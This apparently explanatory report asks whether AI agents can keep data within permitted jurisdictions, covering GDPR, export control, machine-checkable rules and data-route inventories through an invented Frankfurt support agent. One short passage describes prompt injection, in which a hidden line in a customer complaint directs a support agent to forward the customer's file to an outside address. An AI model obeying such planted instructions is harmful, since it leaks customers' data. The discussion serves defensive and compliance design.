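# Can AI agents reliably keep data within the jurisdictions where it is allowed?

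## What it means to limit where an agent's data may go

A privacy law can restrict the countries to which a company sends its customers' records, an export law can restrict who sees an engineering drawing, and a contract can add limits that no law requires. Companies that run computers in several countries have long dealt with such rules, and they now hand part of the work to AI agents. An agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools in a loop. A tool call is a structured request to outside software, for example to send an email or query a database. While working on a task, an agent passes data to servers, programs and people, often without any information about where they are. A transfer takes place whenever this makes data available in another jurisdiction. Where the law counts viewing, letting someone abroad view a document on a screen is also a transfer.

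### The agent's loop

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how OpenAI's software-writing agent, Codex, runs. The agent program combines its standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request into one text. The context is all the text the model receives at one step, including earlier tool results. The program sends the context to an inference endpoint, the server on which the model runs. The model returns either an answer for the user or a request for a tool call. If it requests a tool call, the program carries out the call, adds the result to the context and sends everything back to the endpoint. This repeats until the model answers without requesting another tool. One user request can lead to hundreds of tool calls.

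Data can move at every step of this cycle. To build the context, the program copies files or database rows from where they are stored to the machine that runs the agent. The model call sends the context to the endpoint. The tool call sends its arguments (a search phrase, the body of an email, a paragraph to translate) to the software that handles it, and the result may contain data with its own limits on where it can go. The final answer goes to a user, who may be travelling in another jurisdiction.

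Each model call transfers data, which is easy to overlook because it doesn't look like sending anything to anyone. In Codex, each call carries the complete history, because OpenAI chose a design that doesn't require the server to store earlier requests. Suppose a run has forty model calls, with a tool call after each of the first thirty-nine. If the third tool call returns a customer record, that record goes to the endpoint thirty-seven times. If the endpoint changes country at call thirty, the whole history goes there too, even though the model's output contains no unusual request. Shortening the history also involves a transfer, because when a conversation grows too long, Codex sends it to a special endpoint, which returns a condensed version that is partly encrypted and opaque.

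An endpoint's address also does not reliably show where the computation runs. *HACO* (2026), a paper on making language-model systems more reliable, collects public documentation from several platforms. On some of them, the developer calls one stable address while the provider chooses where to run the computation based on spare capacity or load. Customers can often narrow the choice. Google's Vertex AI has regional endpoints as well as a global one, and OpenAI offers a regional setting for each project. But Anthropic's own location setting offers only the United States or the whole world, according to *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of the controls that can govern a model while it runs. A customer who needs European inference would have to use a cloud platform's regional deployment of the same model.

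### Residency, sovereignty and export control

Data residency is a requirement to store or process data in specified places, and it sometimes also limits where the people who access the data may be. The Government of Canada's 2018 white paper *Data Sovereignty and Public Cloud* cites British Columbia's guidelines for public bodies, which required personal information to be "only stored in and accessed from inside Canada", with a few exceptions. Storing files on a server in Vancouver would not have been enough if a contractor read them from Seattle. Cloud companies sell residency as a product. Microsoft's EU Data Boundary, completed in 2025, aims to keep customers' data within the EU and the European Free Trade Association, according to testimony by Corine de Bilbao, the president of Microsoft France, to a French parliamentary inquiry (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 44*, 2026).

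Data sovereignty concerns whose laws and orders apply to data, wherever it is stored. A disk in Frankfurt can satisfy every residency rule and still be subject to an American court's orders if an American company controls it. The CLOUD Act, a US statute whose central clause appears in govinfo's *§ 2713. Required preservation and disclosure of communications and records* (2018), obliges providers to disclose data under their control whether it is inside or outside the United States. heise online's *Not sovereign* reports that Anton Carniaux of Microsoft, under oath at a French Senate hearing in 2025, would not guarantee that the company would never pass data to the US government without French consent, though he added that the situation had never arisen. De Bilbao told the Assemblée nationale that a CLOUD Act order for content needs a judge and probable cause of a specific, serious crime,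 and that the EU's own rules on electronic evidence also apply to data wherever it is. That is a fair answer about criminal investigations, but the main concern in the Canadian white paper was US intelligence law, under which the company might have to hand over data without telling Canada. A newer Canadian paper, summarised in The Canadian Press' *Data stored in Canada can be subject to foreign courts* (2025), concludes that the government keeps full legal control only if it runs the service itself or uses providers that operate completely under Canadian jurisdiction. A company therefore settles most of its sovereignty question when it picks suppliers, and an agent can't fix a bad choice later by using a nearer server from the same supplier.

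Export control law restricts sending listed technology or technical data to certain countries or persons. Under *§ 734.13 Export* (2016), a rule of the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), releasing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country of citizenship or permanent residency. Under BIS's *§ 734.15 Release*, a release includes visual inspection that reveals the technology. So an agent that displays a controlled drawing to a foreign visitor in a US office may have exported it, even if the file never left the company's US servers. US controls can also follow an item abroad, since BIS's *Part 734* covers items of US origin wherever they are. The EU's definition of export, in the text that EU Monitor reproduces, includes making technology available electronically to people outside the customs territory.

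### Why ordinary software is easier to confine

A payroll program sends salaries to a bank and tax forms to a tax office. Its developers fixed both destinations in advance, so an administrator can list them, find out where each one is and block traffic to anywhere else at the firewall. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at institutions including Google, Nvidia and several universities, gives the similar example of Android, where developers choose an app's permissions from a fixed list because the app performs a fixed range of tasks. An agent's range of tasks isn't fixed, because the user describes each task in ordinary language and the agent decides as it runs which tools to call and what data to give them.

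A tool's network address therefore reveals little about where data goes. An email tool has one address but can send data to any mailbox, and the model fills in the recipient. Bolin notes that outside tool servers may also change the tools they offer mid-conversation, and that Codex's sandbox, which restricts file and network access, does not cover them.

In *Agent Security Meets Regulatory Reality*, Guda, Kalaga and Vishnu (2026) describe using agents to check the identity of applicants for a consumer credit product, work that people and a rules engine had done before. Unlike the rules engine, the agents needed a retrieval store (a searchable collection of documents from which they draw passages) and a model endpoint, and customer data could leave the permitted environment at either one. The paper identifies the endpoint as the hardest part of the data's path to constrain because a third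 party often runs it, frequently in another jurisdiction, and it receives whatever context the agent sends. The paper also points out that the usual design has no checkpoint between the model's decision to call a tool and the tool's effect, so somebody has to build one.

Agents differ from ordinary software in degree. An agent with two tools, each tied to a single known address, is not much harder to confine than the payroll program, as long as its endpoint stays in one place. Confining an agent gets harder when it has open-ended tools such as email, a web browser or a command line, which are the tools that make agents useful.

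Outsiders can also influence the agent's choices through prompt injection. In this attack, someone plants instructions in text the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a file, so that the model treats them as orders. For instance, a line hidden in a customer's complaint could direct a support agent to forward that customer's whole file to an outside address.

### A support agent in Frankfurt

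In an invented, legally simplified case, a turbine manufacturer runs a support agent on a server in Frankfurt. The agent reads customer record A, which may go to Germany, France and Ireland; turbine drawing B, which may go to Germany and the United States; and payment record C, which may go to Germany and India. These lists name only countries, whereas a real rule might also depend on the purpose, licences and the recipient's nationality. Such lists are plausible, though. *Dual use export controls*, an official EUR-Lex summary of the EU's rules for goods and technology with both civil and military uses, lists the United States, but not India, among the destinations that the EU's general export authorisations cover under certain conditions.

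The agent normally uses a model endpoint in Frankfurt and falls back to one in Virginia when Frankfurt is full or down. It can call a translation tool whose maker does not disclose where it runs. It can pass part of a task to a sub-agent, a second agent working under its direction, in Bangalore. It can also write to a colleague in Dublin and an engineer in Detroit.

| Destination | Customer record A | Turbine drawing B | Payment record C |
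|---|---|---|---|
| Model endpoint, Frankfurt | allowed | allowed | allowed |
| Fallback endpoint, Virginia | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |
| Translation tool, location undisclosed | unknown | unknown | unknown |
| Sub-agent, Bangalore | forbidden | forbidden | allowed |
| Colleague, Dublin | allowed | forbidden | forbidden |
| Engineer, Detroit | forbidden | allowed | forbidden |

No known destination outside Frankfurt may receive more than one of the three items. Once the context holds any two of them, the whole context may go only to Germany.

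Suppose a customer in Lyon reports, in French, that a turbine vibrates. The agent opens record A for the service history and drawing B to identify the part, then drafts an email to Detroit. The email may include the drawing but not the customer's details. While the agent is drafting, the Frankfurt endpoint reaches capacity, and the next model call goes to Virginia with record A in the context. The email and the model call can both break the limit on A, but only the email appears in the model's output. Nobody at the company can tell whether the translation tool is allowed to receive the French complaint.

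### Knowing, following and enforcing

To apply the limit, the model needs both the rule for the data and the location of the receiver. If the company writes into the agent's instructions that record A stays in Germany, France and Ireland, but the model has no information about where the translation tool processes data, it has no basis for deciding whether it may send the record there.

A model may break the limit even if it can recite the rule when asked. It may paste the customer's details into the email to Detroit because the task seems to require it, because the rule is a hundred pages back in the context, or because of a prompt injection.

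The surrounding system, meaning everything outside the model, may or may not enforce the limit. It includes the program that runs the loop, the network, and the permissions on each tool. A gateway that blocked every message carrying record A to an American address would enforce that limit even if the model had no information about it. The model cannot control the switch to Virginia, even if it has full information about the limit and follows every instruction.

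*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* relies almost entirely on enforcement. It argues that designers should treat the model as an untrusted component and block prohibited actions, whether they result from an attack, an error or a bad objective in the model itself. On this view, no violation has occurred if the system stops a prohibited action before it takes effect. This seems right for a legal limit, since an accidental transfer is still a transfer. The model's conduct still matters, because the paper accepts that a well-behaved model reduces the burden on the defences. The paper also accepts that enforcing a policy correctly does not show that the policy captures what people meant by it. A gateway also needs information about where data would go, and it can determine the translation tool's location no better than the model can.

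Research on agent security has mostly ignored physical location. Guda and colleagues found data residency largely absent from the field's lists of threats, which treat the model as a fixed resource and leave out the country where it runs. The position paper is an example. It sorts eleven real attacks by the security principles they broke, and in its two main cases the data ends up at an attacker's server or an unknown domain, with no country mentioned. Research on computing infrastructure pays more attention to location. *AI Inference as Relocatable Electricity Demand* (2026), which examines moving model computation to places with better energy supply, restricts each task to sites where it may legally run, but leaves detailed modelling of those rules to future work. *Beyond Training* rates restricting inference to chosen jurisdictions as ready for use today. Both papers address where the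 model runs, which covers only one or two rows of the Frankfurt table.

The neglect also limits what we can learn about jurisdiction from existing security experiments. A typical test checks whether data reached an attacker's server, where no data should go. By contrast, the colleague in Dublin is an honest employee who may see record A but not drawing B.

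## Writing the legal limit as a rule a machine can check

The Frankfurt company has written its limits as lists of countries, but most laws on data transfers allow them under conditions that also depend on who receives the data and why. A check that follows such laws needs six inputs: the class of data, the destination country, the recipient's status (such as employer, nationality or certification), the operator of the receiving system and its owners, the purpose of the transfer, and the form of the data (such as a full record or a total over many records). The check then allows the transfer, blocks it or refers it to a person.

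### Conditional transfer under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets personal data move freely between member states. Its Chapter V restricts transfers to third countries, meaning countries outside the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Article 44 permits such a transfer only if the sender meets the chapter's conditions. Luxembourg's data regulator, the CNPD, reproduces the article in *Transfers of personal data to third countries or international organisations*.

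The GDPR never defines "transfer", but the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), the joint body of the EU's data regulators, does in its *Guidelines 05/2021* (2023). A transfer takes place when an organisation subject to the GDPR makes personal data available to a separate organisation in a third country. Companies in the same group can count as separate. So sending a customer record to the Bangalore sub-agent would be a transfer if an Indian subsidiary or an outside host ran the sub-agent, but not if the Frankfurt manufacturer ran it on its own machines. The EDPB adds that a company remains responsible for data it handles abroad without a transfer, and may even have to stop employees from taking laptops to certain countries. The absence of a transfer is therefore not enough reason for a checker to allow a message.

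According to the Irish Data Protection Commission's *Transfers of Personal Data to Third Countries or International Organisations*, the first thing to check for in a transfer is an adequacy decision, a finding by the European Commission that a country protects personal data well enough. Without one, the sender can use safeguards such as standard contractual clauses, which are contract terms the European Commission has approved. The sender must then assess whether the data will have protection essentially equivalent to the EU's. Article 49 adds exceptions for specific situations, such as explicit consent.

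For the United States, the adequacy decision rests on the EU-US Data Privacy Framework, which took effect in 2023 and covers only the companies that have joined it. Duball (2026) reports in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* that it had more than 3,700 members in November 2026. The EU's Court of Justice struck down both of the framework's predecessors. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul this one, and lost in September 2025. In his appeal (Official Journal of the European Union, *Case C-703/25 P*, 2025), he argues that the US Data Protection Review Court, which handles Europeans' complaints about American surveillance, is neither independent nor a tribunal established by law. He also objects that US agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation, and that the president can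 secretly update the permitted aims of such collection. The Court of Justice had not ruled on the appeal by 19 November 2026.

Enforcement of the framework is also disputed. In June 2026 the US Supreme Court decided in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the framework's promises, without cause. *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, by the privacy group noyb, argues that the framework has lost its basis, because the European Commission's decision relies on the FTC 259 times and EU treaty law requires independent oversight. Noyb's honorary chair, Max Schrems, brought the cases against both of the framework's predecessors. American and European officials disagree with noyb. Duball reports that Alex Greenstein of the US Commerce Department said the FTC can still enforce companies' commitments, and that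 Louisa Klingvall of the European Commission said the judgment does not affect other transfer tools, such as standard clauses. Klingvall's point holds for *Slaughter*, but a win for Latombe could unsettle both the framework and the clauses, because his objections concern surveillance, which also matters for the clauses' equivalence assessment.

The check should therefore look up the framework's current status and the recipient's membership at the time of each transfer, rather than rely on "United States: adequate" written into the code. If the framework doesn't cover the recipient, the check should look for an approved safeguard that covers this recipient and this class of data, and refer the case to a person if it finds none.

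Record A's list of Germany, France and Ireland is stricter than the GDPR, which would also allow Spain, as well as the Virginia endpoint if the operator had joined the framework and the other GDPR duties were met. The list must therefore come from another source, such as a contract with the customer, and the rule should record that source. Otherwise someone may later loosen the rule because the GDPR permits the transfer.

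### Localisation in China and India

*Qompliance* (Oudejans, 2022), a master's thesis on checking data movements, distinguishes restrictions on moving data from requirements to store it locally. A local-storage law may allow a copy to be sent abroad as long as the data is also stored in the country. China combines the two kinds of rule, while India's rule for payment data limits how long a copy may be kept abroad.

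Article 40 of China's Personal Information Protection Law requires operators of critical infrastructure, and organisations that handle personal data above a certain volume, to store personal data collected in China inside the country. They need a government security assessment before sending it abroad. Under rules the Cyberspace Administration of China issued in March 2024, organisations that don't operate critical infrastructure need the assessment once they have sent abroad, since 1 January of the current year, ordinary personal data on at least a million people or sensitive data on at least 10,000. For smaller volumes they can usually use a standard contract or a certification, and below 100,000 people with no sensitive data they generally need neither. An automated check therefore needs to account for the data class, the type of organisation, the running total for the year and the exemptions,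 such as the one for data needed for a contract like a hotel booking.

The Reserve Bank of India's 2018 direction on payment data requires payment companies to store the full transaction data only in India. The bank's later guidance allows processing abroad if the company deletes the foreign copy and brings the data back to India within one business day or 24 hours of processing, whichever is sooner. When a payment crosses the border, a copy of the domestic part may also stay abroad. Apart from that exception, a checker can allow a transfer to Germany only on the condition that the data is deleted there and returned on time. If an inference provider kept the prompts for thirty days, it would break the rule even though the checker had correctly allowed the call.

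### US rules on technology and bulk data

US export control applies to technology even when no personal data is involved. Under the BIS regulations, whether an export needs a licence depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use. A turbine drawing might need no licence for a repair in Germany but need one if the German buyer is on a list of restricted parties or plans to use the technology in a missile. The check looks up the classification against the country, screens the recipient, and requests details of the end use. For a release to a person, it also needs that person's citizenship or permanent residency, because of the deemed-export rule. If the export needs a licence, the check looks for one that covers the item and recipient, or for an exception in the regulations.

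The US Justice Department's rule on bulk sensitive data, 28 CFR Part 202, took effect in April 2025. It restricts dealings that give countries of concern, including China, Russia and Iran, or people and companies tied to them, access to large amounts of sensitive data about Americans. The threshold depends on the type of data and is, for example, more than 100 people for human genomic data, 10,000 for health or financial data, and 100,000 for combinations of ordinary identifiers. The rule still applies if the data is encrypted or pseudonymised. It prohibits selling such data to these recipients, and allows supplier, employment and investment agreements with them only under security requirements set by the US government's cybersecurity agency.

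Ownership matters more than location in this rule. A company in Dublin counts as a covered recipient if a Chinese company owns half of it. A foreign contractor who works for a covered company from another country can also count. A US hospital's agent that sends patient records to the Dublin company's translation service has to check who owns the service, because its location doesn't show that.

The Chinese and American thresholds also require a record of earlier transfers. Suppose an agent sends the same covered recipient the health records of 50 new patients in each call. The first 200 calls cover 10,000 people, and call 201 crosses the threshold, although it looks just like the calls before it. The American rule counts over the previous twelve months, and several agents may be sending data to the same recipient, so they need a shared total as well as their own call histories.

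### What a list of regions leaves out

Software can apply a region rule correctly. *Agentic Orchestration of EDC Data Space Retrieval* (2026) tested this with an agent retrieving data in a data space, a system in which organisations offer data to one another under machine-readable conditions. The providers' policies required the recipient to be in the EU, in Germany, or in the German state of Lower Saxony. A recipient in Hannover met all three requirements. One in Munich failed only the Lower Saxony requirement, those in Paris and Madrid met only the EU requirement, and one in San Francisco received nothing. The experiment is good evidence that software can check a recipient's location against a policy once it has the right location. Because it tested geography separately from other policy conditions, it provides little evidence about cases where location alone doesn't determine whether sharing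 is allowed.

Remote access is one such case. Under the EDPB's guidelines, a transfer takes place if a support company in a third country views personal data on an EU server to fix a fault. No transfer takes place if an employee of a Polish company opens the company's database during a business trip abroad, because the employee is part of the company. Under export control, by contrast, an employee who takes a controlled drawing on a trip to India has exported it there, though a licence exception may apply. The check therefore needs the viewer's employer for personal data and the viewer's current location for the drawing.

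The engineer in Detroit may be a citizen of India on a temporary work visa. The list for drawing B includes the United States, so a region check allows the email. But if the drawing contains controlled US technology, showing it to the engineer counts as an export to India, which is not on the list. This problem would not arise if the engineer were a US permanent resident, because the regulations don't treat permanent residents as foreign persons. A similar rule covers releases outside the United States, so a colleague's nationality can matter in Frankfurt too. The company's export-control office can give the checker a yes or no for each person and drawing, which keeps citizenship data out of the agent's context.

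The third gap concerns foreign orders to a provider whose servers are local. The EDPB gives the example of a Danish company that hires an EU subsidiary of a foreign group. The subsidiary processes the data only in the EU, and nobody outside the EU has access, but a foreign law also applies to it. Hiring the subsidiary is not a transfer, but any later disclosure of the data to a foreign authority is. If the subsidiary discloses data against the Danish company's instructions, the subsidiary becomes legally responsible in its own right. The Danish company must assess this risk before it signs, because the GDPR allows it to use only suppliers that offer sufficient guarantees.

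Other laws restrict disclosure to foreign authorities. Article 48 of the GDPR generally recognises a foreign court's order for data only if the order is based on an international agreement. China's personal information law forbids handing data stored in China to foreign courts or police without official approval. A provider that operates in several countries can therefore receive an order to disclose data that another country's law requires it to withhold. A checker on the agent's calls can't prevent this disclosure, because the provider can hand over the data without any call from the agent. The checker can only block calls to providers that the company has not approved, so its inputs must include the operator and the operator's parent company, even when every server is in Frankfurt.

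### Searching for a plan that obeys

Database researchers have worked on a related problem, which arises when a company runs a query on tables kept in several countries. The query optimiser is the part of a database that chooses a plan, or sequence of steps, for computing the answer. It normally looks for the fastest plan, even if one step copies a restricted table abroad. *Compliant Geo-distributed Data Processing in Action* (Beedkar, Brekardin and colleagues, 2021) presents a system that looks for a fast plan among those that obey the limits on moving data.

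Each site first declares which data may leave, where the data may go and in what form. *Agora* (Traub, Kaoudi and colleagues, 2019), a proposal for a shared market in data and computing, gives an example in which only aggregated or anonymised data may leave Europe and nothing may leave Asia. Suppose a European site holds two million orders, an Asian site holds a short list of product costs, and an analyst wants the profit on each product. The fastest plan is probably to copy the cost list to Europe, but the Asian rule forbids that, and copying the orders to Asia would break the European rule. Instead, the European site can add up its sales for each product and send only the totals to Asia, where the other site calculates the profit.

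The optimiser finds such a plan by working up from the tables. For each step, it finds the places where all of the step's inputs may go, because the step can run only there. It then works out where the result may go, which can include more places if, for example, the step adds up sales and the rules restrict totals less than individual sales. The optimiser discards any plan with a step that can't run anywhere and picks the most efficient of the rest. If the analyst needs the answer in Berlin, no plan obeys both rules, and the system can reject the query before moving any data. In experiments on a standard database benchmark spread over several locations, this search added little overhead to ordinary optimisation.

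The set calculation applies directly to agents. A context that holds both record A and drawing B may go only to jurisdictions in the intersection of their two lists, {Germany}.

Agents can also use a database method that pairs a limit with an action to take when a result breaks it. In *Data Flow Control* (2026), a policy is written P = (S, B, F), where S is the set of sources, B is a condition on results derived from them, and F is the action taken if a result breaks the condition. One policy in the paper requires every result drawn from a table of receipts to come from a single user, and removes results that don't. If several policies apply, a result must satisfy all of them, and the harshest response applies if it doesn't. Stopping the query takes precedence over removing a row, which takes precedence over changing the row's contents. The paper's predecessor, *Please Don't Kill My Vibe*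 (2025), adds the check by rewriting the agent's database query, which avoids keeping a full record of where each result came from. This added almost no overhead for most benchmark queries in a test that dropped any row based on fewer than 1,500 contributing records.

These methods protect data on its way out of a database. They depend on each database operation being exactly defined, so that the software can trace which rows went into a total. A language model's summary doesn't show which records went into it, and any record in the model's context may have influenced any sentence.

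The search does not transfer well to agents, because an optimiser has the whole query before it starts. Oudejans's system also reads the complete query, works out which data it uses, and checks that against the rules before anything runs. But the support agent may decide to open drawing B only after it reads in record A that a bearing failed last year. There is no finished plan to check, so the checker has to assess each call as the agent makes it.

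Checking one call at a time can let the agent make a permitted call that rules out useful later ones. If the agent opens A and then B, which it may do in Frankfurt, it can't use the Virginia endpoint afterwards, even for a question about the drawing alone, because A is still in the context. An optimiser given the whole task would have handled A and B in separate contexts. Companies can get some of the same benefit by fixing the plan in advance. The identity-checking agents that Guda and colleagues describe follow a set order: verify the documents, fetch credit-bureau data, check which payment policy applies, and decide whether the applicant needs further checks. A checker could test every route through that sequence before the agents run, but the fixed order leaves them much less freedom to choose the next step.

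### The rules for Frankfurt

The table below turns the invented company's limits into rules. In this example, a customer contract limits record A, drawing B contains controlled US technology, and record C comes from an Indian payment company whose contract passes on a 24-hour limit for copies abroad. "Approved" means the company has assessed the operator, including its parent company and the foreign laws that apply to it.

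| Data | Destination | Recipient | Operator | Purpose | Form | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Germany, France, Ireland | support staff or contracted supplier | own or approved | this customer's case | any | allow |
| A | any other known country | any | any | any | identifies the customer | block |
| A | any other known country | any | own or approved | this customer's case | identifying details removed | refer |
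| B | Germany, United States | cleared by the export-control office | own or approved | turbine repair | any | allow |
| B | Germany, United States | not cleared, or not yet checked | any | any | any | block, then refer |
| B | any other known country | any | any | any | any | block |
| C | India | payment company or its supplier | approved | payment query | any | allow |
| C | Germany | payment staff or contracted supplier | own or approved | payment query | copy deleted within 24 hours | allow |
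| C | any other known country | any | any | any | any | block |
| any | unknown | any | any | any | any | block, then refer |
| any | no rule above fits | any | any | any | any | block, then refer |

A message that contains several items is blocked if any item is blocked, referred if any item is referred and none is blocked, and allowed only if every item is allowed.

The rules change some of the answers the list of countries gave. The Detroit engineer may now receive the drawing only after clearance, and the Virginia endpoint may receive it only if the provider restricts access to cleared staff. Record A still can't go to Virginia, so when the Frankfurt endpoint is full, an agent with A in its context has to wait. The colleague in Dublin may read A while working on that customer's case, but not to build a marketing list.

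The translation tool falls under the rule for unknown destinations, so the checker blocks the French complaint. A wrong block wastes time, but the company can't reliably undo a transfer once the data has arrived. Here the block does little harm, because the model at the Frankfurt endpoint can probably translate the complaint itself. Where there is no such substitute, the staff who handle the referral should ask the supplier in which countries it processes the text and which companies have access to it. They should then record the answer in the table, so that they don't face the same referral every day and start approving it out of habit.

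Rules also need dates. Guda and colleagues give a procedure that looks up the policies for a workflow and jurisdiction, keeps those that someone has approved and that are in force today, and selects the newest. If none remains, the procedure stops and the case goes to a person. In their own deployment, an outdated policy stayed in the agents' document store because human sign-off delayed its replacement, and the agents kept demanding extra verification from customers who no longer needed it until internal auditors found the error. This error made the checks too strict, but an outdated transfer rule could just as easily keep allowing data to go to the United States after a court had struck down the framework that permitted it.

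### Judgements that stay with people

Software can't reliably test some conditions, commonly whether a transfer is necessary, but it can check whether a person has decided them. The GDPR has an exception for transfers that a contract with the customer requires, and noyb gives booking a hotel as an example. A hotel in New York can't hold a room without some details of the guest. It's harder to say whether the Detroit engineer needs the customer's name to diagnose a vibration, and a turbine serial number would probably be enough. If the agent decides alone, the system responsible for finishing the task also judges whether the transfer is necessary. Having a person decide in advance which fields each kind of repair requires would be safer.

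A record of consent doesn't establish that the consent is valid. For a transfer under Article 49, the person must agree explicitly after learning of the risks, and can later withdraw. Software can check who agreed, when, to which transfer, and whether they have withdrawn, but it can't easily tell whether they understood the explanation or had a real choice. South Korea's privacy law makes consent a common condition for sending personal data abroad, as Oudejans notes, so a company there may have to judge whether consent is valid more often than one in Frankfurt.

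The adequacy of safeguards is harder still, because it depends on foreign law and how authorities apply it. Courts and regulators disagree about the United States after years of litigation, and a checker can't settle the matter by reading a contract. It can check that a signed assessment exists and hasn't expired. Checks on safeguards applied to the data have the same limit. *CamFlow* (2015), a system for tracking data in cloud services, turns "European personal data sent to the US must be anonymised" into a search for any path from EU data to US data that bypasses an anonymisation step. The search can show that the step took place, but the paper doesn't cover the quality of the anonymisation.

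Software can help people draft the rules. *CBCMS* (2024), a system for managing cross-border transfers, defines a common language for policies and trains a model to write them from the data's category, its sensitivity and the jurisdictions involved. This could save a lawyer much of the work in filling in a table like the one above. A lawyer is still needed, because a generated rule can be machine-readable and still misstate the law, and the checker would then enforce the mistake on every call.

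## Listing every route by which data can leave

The checker in Frankfurt can apply its rules only to transfers it examines. If the company forgets that a monitoring service keeps a copy of every prompt, the checker will not apply any rule to that copy. The company therefore needs an inventory of hops, which are movements of data from one system or person to another.

Even when a model runs on site, data can leave through the services that carry its inputs and outputs. *From Hosted Service to Field-Owned Infrastructure* (Fergus, 2026) describes software that identifies animals in pictures from motion-triggered cameras and emails alerts to field teams. Five organisations in the United Kingdom and Kenya use it. The model runs on a computer that the field organisation owns, so inference stays on site. But if the cameras send their pictures by email, every picture passes through the mail provider's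 servers, including pictures of passers-by and pictures that poachers could use to find rhinoceroses. The alerts also contain pictures, which leave the site if they go through an outside mail server. To keep everything local, the cameras have to upload directly to the organisation's own computer, and the alerts have to go through a mail server on its own network.

### What to record for each hop

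The inventory starts from a real task. Someone who knows the system follows the task from the user's request to the final answer and notes every point where data passes to another machine, company or person. They then look for copies that outlast the task, such as logs, saved notes and backups. Each hop gets six entries:

- the data, meaning the most that could travel and not just what usually does (for a model call, the whole context)
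- the receiver, under the legal name of the company or person, because some rules depend on ownership or nationality
- the place of processing
- the place of storage, and for how long
- the receiver's subcontractors, which privacy contracts call subprocessors
- what happens when the receiver is full, slow or down

Processing and storage need separate entries because suppliers make separate promises about them. The entry for what happens on failure is the easiest to leave out, since nobody sees a fallback while the system is working normally. Fergus's software never switches models when the chosen one is unavailable, so its entry would be "stops". The Frankfurt company's would be "switches to Virginia". If the documentation doesn't make the fallback clear, the company can force the failure in a test and see where the call goes. If an entry is still unknown after that, the company should write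 "unknown", and the rule for unknown destinations will block the hop.

### Following the data through the agent

One request can involve several models. Microsoft gives the example of Researcher, an agent that can write a report with one model and improve it with another. Each model needs its own row because different companies may run them. Any smaller model that screens prompts for harmful content or condenses a long conversation also needs its own row.

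A tool's row has to include the services that handle data behind the tool. Until August 2023, two of Microsoft's business products, Dynamics 365 and Power Platform, routed customers' outgoing emails, including text and attachments, through a platform that ran only in the United States, according to Microsoft's log of changes to its data boundary. A message from Frankfurt to Dublin could therefore have passed through the United States. Microsoft's *Optional service capabilities that transfer Customer Data or pseudonymized personal data* describes a similar problem with chat bots in Microsoft Teams. Each bot can have only one global endpoint, so a request to one of Microsoft's own bots goes there first and then on to a regional endpoint near the user.

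Data can also leave during retrieval. To make documents searchable, many systems send each one through an embedding model, which turns text into numbers that a computer can compare. If that model runs abroad, drawing B leaves when someone adds it to the index, perhaps weeks before an agent looks for it. Each search also sends the model a query, which may contain a customer's name.

Memory, the notes an agent keeps between tasks, can carry data from one task's context into another's. Suppose the support agent saves a note from record A that a named customer in Lyon has had two bearing failures. A week later, it loads the note while answering a question about drawing B. The model call goes to Virginia, so part of record A reaches the United States even though nobody opened the record that day.

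A sub-agent runs its own loop, with its own endpoint, tools and logs, so it needs its own inventory. Suppose the rules allow payment record C to go to Bangalore but not to Singapore. If the sub-agent in Bangalore sends C to a model in Singapore, it breaks the rules.

Developers also keep traces, step-by-step recordings of a run that help them find faults. A useful trace often contains the full prompts and tool results, so the data in the model calls is also sent somewhere else and kept for longer. Suppliers keep logs too. Microsoft pseudonymises the personal data in its system logs, replacing identifying details so that its operations staff can count the users a fault affects in each region without learning who they are. Pseudonymising data reduces the harm from a transfer, but the GDPR still treats the result as personal data.

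The last route to list is access by support staff. Microsoft (2025) announced that it now stores the logs customers send with support requests, and its own case notes, within the EU and the European Free Trade Association (EFTA), though some Azure cloud services may need extra action by the customer. Staff outside the boundary will still remotely access data stored inside it, according to Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services*. As one safeguard, Microsoft (2024) described virtual desktops that run in the EU and let remote staff view snippets without a file leaving. This avoids storing a copy abroad, but it may still count as a transfer, since the EDPB's definition covers remote viewing by a separate company in a third country.

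### The inventory for Frankfurt

The invented manufacturer's inventory might look like this. Its new details, such as the monitoring company in Dublin, are also invented.

| Hop | Data that could travel | Receiver | Processing | Storage | Subcontractors | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | whole context, up to A, B and C | model provider | Frankfurt | none after the answer | cloud host | switches to Virginia |
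| Translation | complaint, perhaps with details from A | translation company | unknown | unknown | unknown | agent may try another tool |
| Search index | drawing B, search phrases | manufacturer | Frankfurt | Frankfurt | none | returns no results |
| Memory | notes based on A, B or C | manufacturer | Frankfurt | Frankfurt, with a backup in Paris | backup company | restores from Paris |
| Sub-agent | record C and instructions | Indian service company | Bangalore | Bangalore | model provider, location unknown | agent resends the task |
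| Email | message and attachments | colleague in Dublin or engineer in Detroit | mail server in Frankfurt | recipient's mailbox and devices | mail company | server keeps the message and retries |
| Traces | whole context and all tool results | monitoring company | Dublin | Dublin, 30 days | cloud host | Frankfurt server holds them until Dublin recovers |
| Support | up to the whole context | model provider's staff | Frankfurt by day, Virginia at night | Frankfurt | outside support firm | passes the case to another office |

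The original list of destinations left out the trace store, the Paris backup, the night support staff and the sub-agent's model provider. The trace store causes the most problems, even though it is in the EU. It is in Ireland, where record A may go but drawing B and record C may not, and every task that uses B or C sends a copy there in its trace. Moving the store to Frankfurt would fix the location, but the company would still have to delete record C from the traces within 24 hours.

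The Paris backup has the same problem on a smaller scale. The night shift in Virginia breaks the limit on record A whenever a fault report includes that record, even if the model has never run outside Frankfurt.

### Microsoft 365 Copilot as a moving target

Microsoft 365 Copilot draws on an organisation's emails and files to answer questions and edit documents. For customers in the EU and EFTA, the EU Data Boundary is supposed to keep data storage and processing in those countries. Microsoft publishes the exceptions, so an administrator can list many of the routes from its pages, but several entries changed during 2026.

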